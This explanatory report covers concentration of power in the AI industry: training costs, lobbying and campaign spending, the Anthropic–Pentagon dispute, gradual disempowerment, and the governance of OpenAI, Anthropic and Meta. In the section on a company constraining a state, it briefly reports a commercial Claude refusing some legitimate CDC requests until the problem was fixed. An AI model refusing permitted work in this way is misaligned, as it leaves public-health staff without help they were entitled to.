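The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the cost of a frontier training run still grows 3.5-fold a year, or about 43-fold in three years. A company that can afford a $500 million run today would then need more than $21 billion to train a frontier model in 2029. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* contrasts these costs with Facebook's start in a college dormitory. If costs keep growing this fast, even very rich companies may drop out, though the remaining companies would also run out of money if the trend continued for many years.

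A company that operates in several layers of the supply chain has further advantages. It can design chips for its own models, add an AI assistant to software that people already use, and give its own researchers priority when chips are scarce. Frost and colleagues found in their BIS bulletin that the large American technology companies now active in AI each worked in about two of the supply chain's five layers in the early 2000s, and now work in three or four. In recent years these companies also took part in nearly 70% of all investment deals involving developers of AI models. Frost and colleagues point out that integration can reduce costs and speed up innovation, so customers may benefit for years before any harm appears.

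AI may also strengthen the leading companies by doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz described this as the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, where the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Anthropic reports that Claude models were writing 90% of the contributions to its code by September 2026.

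Such acceleration can make a lead matter more even if the rival never falls further behind in time. Suppose a rival always stays six months behind the leader. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the leader's models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the rival's. If AI research assistants cut the doubling time to one month, the leader's models can complete tasks 64 times as long.

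There are reasons to expect less than this. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent acceleration was a factor of about two, far less than the example requires. Better AI can design better experiments, but running them still requires chips. As long as the leading companies sell their best models, rivals can use those models for their own research. A company that kept its best model for internal use would prevent this, but would lose the revenue from selling it.

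Finally, a crash could reduce the number of AI companies. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is due by 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year, so it needs to keep growing quickly. If demand stalled, Anthropic would have to renegotiate with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the few companies rich enough to buy it. Wheeler's comparison of this danger with the railways is fair. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and by 1906 seven groups of investors controlled about two thirds of the country's track.

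New industries often lose most of their early competitors, even without a crash. Frost and colleagues cite research by Martin Beraja and Francisco Buera in which innovative industries begin with intense competition and become concentrated after many firms leave. Synergy's chief analyst expects the same of the new cloud companies and thinks many of them will struggle to make a profit.

A crash can also help newcomers. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and after many of them failed, internet companies could send data very cheaply. Empty data centres might similarly give small AI developers cheap computing power. That opportunity would be shorter, because an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years while a cable lasts for decades.

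### What pushes towards more firms

Although training the best model keeps getting more expensive, matching last year's best keeps getting cheaper. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Companies with real market power don't usually cut prices that much. But customers' bills have not necessarily fallen, since AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do. Lower model prices also don't weaken Nvidia's or TSMC's hold on the supply of AI chips.

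Open-weight models limit how much the leading companies can charge for older capabilities. Estimates of how far these models lag behind the best closed ones depend on the measure. In late 2024 Epoch researchers put the lag at about a year, and in October 2025, using a broader index of tests, they estimated an average of about three months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used the votes of chatbot users and found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one had shrunk from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap is larger on difficult tests. In October 2026 Moonshot, which is known for open-weight models, was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

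A lag of a few months means that no company can charge monopoly prices for a given capability for long. The lag is less reassuring about the most dangerous capabilities, because a company may need only those few months to use them. Open-weight models exist only because their developers choose to publish them, and any developer could stop. Anyone who runs a large one still needs chips from the same suppliers.

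The leading model changes often. GPT-4 led most rankings for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the OECD found that models now stay among the best for their price for only a few months. This turnover is good evidence of competition but weaker evidence that control is widely spread, because the same three companies could take turns in first place for a decade. Customers would benefit from the rivalry, but the boards of those three companies would still decide what the most capable models may do.

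Methods spread quickly too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with similar abilities on many tests, and a paper on how it was trained. Developers can also copy a rival's model through "distillation", by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thought these likely included other AI laboratories distilling its models. On $33 billion of revenue, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from distillation.

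Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake, and it doesn't work on a model they can't query. Restricting a company's most capable model to approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, therefore makes the model harder to copy as well as harder to misuse.

The leading developers are also trying to escape price competition. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that frontier models are largely interchangeable and customers can switch cheaply, so competition will tend to push the price of using a model down to the cost of running it. They expect developers to respond by selling complete applications and working inside their customers' businesses, where leaving is expensive. If they are right, today's low switching costs will not last. A bank that had rebuilt its loan department around one company's agents would have to retrain staff and test everything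 again before it could leave, even if a rival offered a better model at half the price.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

Maximilian Gahntz, a fellow at Mozilla, organised these pressures around two questions: how interchangeable models will become, and how much money it will take to build a competitive one (Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*). The answers give four scenarios. The last column of the table lists possible signs of each.

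| Scenario | Models | Cost of building one | Who gains most | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Makers of applications | New developers match the leaders on hard tests with modest budgets, and prices fall close to running costs |
| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Owners of data centres and chips | Customers switch for small price differences, but no new developers appear |
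| Specialized Frontiers | Different in each field | Low | Firms with rare data or knowledge of an industry | Separate companies lead in medicine, law and engineering, and general models fail to catch them |
| Big AI | Different | High | The few largest developers and technology companies | The leaders raise prices without losing customers, and open-weight models fall further behind |

The evidence at the end of 2026 fits more than one scenario in the table. For everyday questions, the market already looks like Brent Crude AI, named after the type of oil, because users can barely tell the leading models apart. The models still differ widely on difficult programming and security work, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that businesses will pay for better ones, as the Big AI scenario predicts. The rising cost of training makes both low-cost scenarios less likely, at least for general-purpose models.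 Specialized Frontiers could still emerge in fields where the important data are held inside hospitals or factories and developers can't collect them from the internet.

Gahntz argues that all four scenarios carry a risk of excessive concentration somewhere in the supply chain, and that the providers of chips and computing power win in each. He also argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers. Investors who pay those prices are therefore in effect betting on concentration.

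His two questions leave out how fast AI improves AI. A company could start in a Brent Crude market, with models much like its competitors', and pull ahead of them within a year if its research sped up and theirs did not. The scenarios also describe who earns money from AI, which may differ from who decides how people use it. In a Generic AI world, thousands of firms could sell cheap models while one company kept a far more capable one to itself.

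### Executives who warn of concentration

Some prominent warnings about concentration come from people with a commercial interest in AI. Altman fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands, and he runs one of the companies most likely to have that control. He and his co-founders set up OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would dominate AI. Worry about concentration can thus lead people to start another large company and give them an argument for letting it grow.

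Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be a bubble unless its benefits spread well beyond technology firms. Microsoft sells its own models and other companies' through its cloud, so it gains when many businesses adopt AI and when no single developer can dictate terms to it. The same concern about concentrated power would apply to cloud providers, including Microsoft, which has 19% of the cloud market.

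Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has often warned Europeans against depending on a few American companies for AI. He has a commercial interest in this warning because Mistral sells an alternative, but it may still be correct. Market shares in the lower layers of the AI supply chain support it better than Mistral's own position does. Mistral uses Nvidia's chips, and its shareholders include both Nvidia and ASML.

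## How AI companies gain influence over politics

Altman, Nadella and Mensch all addressed those warnings partly to governments. Besides persuading officials, AI companies affect politics by paying for election campaigns, writing rules for their users, supplying systems that governments come to rely on, and taking part in diplomacy. Some of this influence may do good, since a few of the companies want stricter AI laws than Congress has been willing to pass. But even influence that does good is open to an objection based on a theory of freedom.

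### Good decisions that nobody can overrule

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit considered a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit called this domination, meaning that the master can interfere without having to take account of the slave's interests or opinions. By the same reasoning, a tax does not dominate people who can challenge it in court and vote out the government that set it. For Pettit, people are free when they control the power over them, and being treated well by the powerful is not enough.

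In a hypothetical country, one company's AI runs every hospital, bank and ministry. The company decides who may use the AI and for what, and it always decides well, but no court, regulator or customer can overrule it. A patients' group that wants to use the AI for a new kind of research can only ask the company for permission. On Pettit's account, the company dominates everyone in the country, including the people it helps.

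One reply is that results matter more than who decides. If the company's choices save more lives than a parliament's would, it seems perverse to prefer the parliament. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer also argued that what reduces freedom is the probability of interference, and a company that always decides well is very unlikely to interfere badly.

That reply works for the imagined company because the example assumes its good judgement, which nobody can guarantee in a real company. Suppose a company gets 98% of its decisions right but nobody can reverse the rest, while a parliament gets only 90% right but corrects each mistake after four years. If each makes ten important decisions a year, the parliament has about four uncorrected mistakes in force at any time. The company adds one every five years, so after twenty years it has as many as the parliament, and from then on it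 has more and the gap keeps growing. These numbers are invented, and a company that prevented one irreversible catastrophe might still be worth having. But they show that even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want decisions that people can overrule.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI's reported spending on lobbying the US government rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025. These are small sums for such companies, and their effect is hard to trace. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. When the magazine *Time* published the paper in June 2023, it noted that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act no longer contained wording that would have treated general-purpose systems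 as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same change, and there were reasonable arguments for it. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain, is hard to prove because a rule that suits the industry may also be sensible.

Campaign money is one of the more visible ways AI companies gain influence. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports one national AI standard in place of differing state laws, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates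 who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic earned about that much every four hours in the first nine months of 2026. Meta separately put $65 million into state elections.

The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future chose him as its first target and had spent more than $1 million against him by February 2026, while a group linked to Public First Action had spent $450,000 supporting him. The attack advertisements contained little about AI, so a voter could watch them without learning why they had been funded. They criticised his former employer, the data company Palantir, for its work with the immigration authorities, although a co-founder of Palantir is among Leading the Future's donors.

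A super PAC can also gain from a campaign it loses, if the campaign deters legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills. The model is the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, which she lost. The following year, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Primaries are a sensible place to spend. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on voters' choices in general elections, but they found some effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

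By December 2026, political spending on AI had not produced the federal law either side wanted, and the midterm elections had brought in a Congress with more members who want regulation. The spending did help influence how AI policy was debated. Public First Action's largest known donor is an AI company, so even a voter who wants strict rules on the industry may be choosing a candidate whom an AI company helped pay to promote.

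### Private rule-making

AI companies also make rules that no legislature has voted on. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to any company more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever the customer operated, and expected to lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars as a result. The rule resembles a government sanction, but a customer that Anthropic cut off had no court to appeal to.

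AI companies can influence politics through the documents that define how their models behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rules override the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions override the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026, describes how the model should weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness, and sets a few absolute limits. By late 2025, more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so a change in how it discusses abortion or a war could affect more conversations in a day than any newspaper's editorial line. Unlike many publishers, both companies make their rules public, but this doesn't give users a say in them.

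Not every company rule is worrying, since restaurants also set rules for their customers. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) proposes that private rules threaten people's rights most when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. The article reviews other work and contains no measurements of its own, but these criteria help distinguish worrying rules from ordinary ones. For example, someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help with a poem can use Gemini, but a security firm that OpenAI refuses access to GPT-6 Cyber may have to accept OpenAI's reasons because it has no comparable alternative.

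### What governments depend on

Governments need the companies' knowledge as well as their products. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models before release, but the agreements were voluntary. Officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do therefore depend on the goodwill of companies they may later have to regulate.

Governments also depend on AI companies' systems. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. The price was a bargain for taxpayers, but it was also a way to get thousands of officials used to the products before agencies had to pay full price.

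AI companies' diplomatic status comes partly from this dependence. AI executives had seats at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, which France hosted at Evian. Two years earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies had signed safety commitments in their own names. A seat doesn't give executives a vote, and governments would learn less about AI if they met without the people who build it. The concern is that people whose jobs AI may replace had no comparable standing at Evian. At the International Labour Organization, by contrast, both employers and workers have had votes since 1919.

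### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A 2026 dispute tested how far a supplier can limit a government's use of AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and supplied a special version, Claude Gov. Its contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see directly how the defence department used the model.

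In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use.

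The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never claim a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without limits. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label traditionally applied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it.

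Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a formal finding under a second law, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay critical of the whole industry, notes that OpenAI soon stepped in to replace Anthropic and that Musk's xAI quickly agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems.

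Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law had its own route of appeal. On 26 March, the California court suspended the measures before it, and the government appealed, according to a legal brief by Anthropic (2026). On 8 April, during the US war with Iran, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI in wartime.

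Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government did not trust Anthropic, because of the company's criticism of the department in the press. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

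A month later the Washington court ruled the other way by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the result depended largely on the wording of the two laws.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
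| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The ban resulted from a contract dispute, not from speech |
| Due process | The government should have heard Anthropic first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The Washington majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas had worried at the May hearing that the model might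 not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

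### A company constraining a state, or a state punishing a company

The dispute can be read as a company constraining an elected government. Thayer (2026) took this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that sides with the department. He objected that a company supplying something the military can't do without had reserved control over lawful military uses. Americans did not elect Amodei and cannot vote him out. The worry has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) that the military had used Claude in the January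 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic can equally be read as a state punishing a company. If the government had merely distrusted Anthropic's product, it would have stopped buying it, but it also tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Hegseth had threatened to call Anthropic either a danger to national security or essential to it, and his department kept negotiating with the company after the ban. By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that it had become a target because it refused the two uses and said so publicly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026).

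Both accounts are largely right, because they describe different acts. Anthropic did try to limit what a government could lawfully do, and the government's response went far beyond changing supplier. But Anthropic's limits could only inconvenience the department, because the company had offered to help it move to another supplier and several were willing. That would be different if every frontier company insisted on the same terms. The government's power over Anthropic was harder to escape, although it did not stop the company from raising $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, as Adevărul reported.

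The Washington ruling also gives the government power over suppliers in general. National Law Review points out that, under the court's reasoning, a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

Congress, rather than the company or the executive branch, should have decided how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens. But Congress had not updated surveillance law for AI, so the company's contract terms set limits that should have been set by statute, and the executive branch responded by using its purchasing power.

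### When institutions no longer need people

Governments take account of ordinary people because of elections and courts, but also because institutions need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, starts from this need. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people power even where the law gives them little. A government that treats its population too badly may face strikes, unpaid taxes or soldiers who refuse to shoot.

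Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI will become cheaper and better than people at more kinds of work, and that competition will push companies and governments to use it. Wages would become a smaller part of the economy, so states would come to rely on taxes from AI and the companies that own it. Automated offices and police forces would depend less on people's willingness to obey. Each change would weaken a reason to care what people want, and the changes would reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence laws and culture. They think this could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans the outcome.

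They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so need to bargain less with taxpayers. Norway doesn't fit the comparison well, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most of them no longer work, but many democracies treat them very well because they vote. People can therefore keep their legal rights after they stop being economically useful.

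The objection is strong for countries that already have firm institutions, as Norway did before it found oil. But pensioners' votes count because officials carry out the results of elections and soldiers don't overturn them, and AI might do those jobs too. Pensioners also have working children who expect to grow old themselves. There has not yet been a country where hardly anyone's work was needed. The argument is best taken as a reason to protect people's legal control over AI while they still have other kinds of bargaining power.

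### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

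Power centralisation ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the difference between first and fourth is negligible. On average, experts put the chance of power centralisation causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and at 11% if they took practical, affordable precautions. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

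The result shows that many specialists take the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence about AI companies in particular. The category covered any "entities or groups", including governments, and combined concentrated power with unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert worried about inequality would have given the same answer as one worried about a small group seizing power. People who agree to take part in a survey of AI risks may also be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do. The 18% is therefore better evidence of how experts rank this risk against others than of how likely it is.

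### The East India Company

Critics of technology companies often compare them to the East India Company, whose history shows how much political power a private firm can gain. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 as a trading company. After military victories in Bengal, it gained the right in 1765 to collect taxes from some 20 million people. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as the British army, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019).

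Parliament had trouble controlling the East India Company, which it also relied on. From 1767 the company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. When it ran out of money in 1772, after a famine in Bengal that may have killed millions, the government lent it £1.4 million and imposed the first serious regulation on it. A government board began supervising the company's political decisions in 1784. The company lost its monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and stopped trading in 1833, but it kept governing much of India until 1858, when it lost power after a large rebellion.

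AI companies' relationship with the state resembles the East India Company's. British politicians learned about India largely from the company's employees, many of them held its shares, and they needed its money. Governments today learn about frontier AI largely from the companies that build it, and their economies increasingly depend on the industry's investment. Company rule in India ended 93 years after the company gained its tax rights in 1765, and a crisis prompted much of the reform.

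The comparison is much weaker on force and monopoly. The East India Company had an army and a legal right to exclude competitors, and AI companies have neither. The Department of Defense even ordered one of them removed from its systems within 180 days. AI companies' customers can also leave, whereas Bengali farmers could not choose who collected their taxes.

In 1858 the British Crown took over the company's territories and its army. Indians had no more control over the Crown than over the company, and they remained under British rule until 1947.

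## Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Some people hope that AI companies will show the restraint that politics has not imposed. Amodei offered Anthropic's record as evidence in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that the company had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race, at a real commercial cost. Anthropic was also the first company to publish a policy requiring stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and he said the others followed within months. He thought Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well".

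This kind of restraint depends on someone inside the company who can stop a profitable project and will do so despite pressure from investors, staff and rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed unusual structures to give someone that power, and OpenAI's has already faced a serious test.

### OpenAI's board crisis

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Donations could not pay for enough computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. It capped investors' returns, and the earliest investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

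On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend, and on Monday Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed. Many of the employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

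The board had the legal right to remove Altman. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old one had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. But the directors could not stop the staff from taking their knowledge to Microsoft, and without the staff they would have controlled very little.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often suppose. The law firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to a dispute over a dangerous model, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't check them. The directors also explained themselves badly, and more of the staff might have supported them if they had shown good evidence of danger.

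### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed a revised restructuring in October. This turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and held a stake then worth $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

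The attorneys general also obtained terms on safety. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. But at first the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors, who would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. In March 2025 the judge declined to block the restructuring while the case continued. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman removed and the restructuring reversed. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. SFist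 reported that a question about competition law remained open and that Musk's lawyer was preparing an appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. The main limits on the company today come from two state officials with legal power over charities, so these limits are poor evidence that a company can govern itself.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it described an extra safeguard in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Five trustees with no financial interest in the company would choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. They now choose four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. That committee includes Anthropic's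 president, Daniela Amodei, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees in office: the head of a global-health charity, the head of a security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do it.

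The founders' share carries 50.1% of general votes, enough to decide the other three seats. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, the share lapses after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

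People have disputed for years whether anyone can overrule the trust. Lawyers who worked on the original design explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that too little was public for outsiders to judge how easily shareholders could change the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later argued that the company's charter protects the trust better than the earlier two pieces suggested.

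If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus shows that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, which they hold largely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This would give Anthropic's staff a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff overruled their board by threatening to leave. No conflict between the trust and the founders has become public, so nobody knows how the trust would behave in one.

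Meta has nothing comparable. Zuckerberg holds special shares with ten votes each, which give him a voting majority and let him elect every director. He can choose caution without anyone's approval, and he can reverse that choice just as easily. In September 2026 he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

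| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose board chooses its own successors | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, on the terms agreed in 2025 |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four and the founders' share decides three | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody inside the company |

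### Promises and what outsiders could check

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, let outside experts test them too, and protect the models' parameters from theft. Nine more joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). On average, companies earned about half the available points overall and only 17% for protecting parameters. A company with good security may prefer not to describe it, so outsiders can't tell from a low score whether the company broke its promise.

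Also in July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and the magazine *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the computing power. The public learned this only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

The 16 companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a stronger promise. Each would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The documents setting out these levels were due by February 2025. Musk's xAI had published only a draft by then, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing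 the model's safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments, which Google denied. Outsiders could check whether companies published on time, but not whether they applied their risk thresholds honestly.

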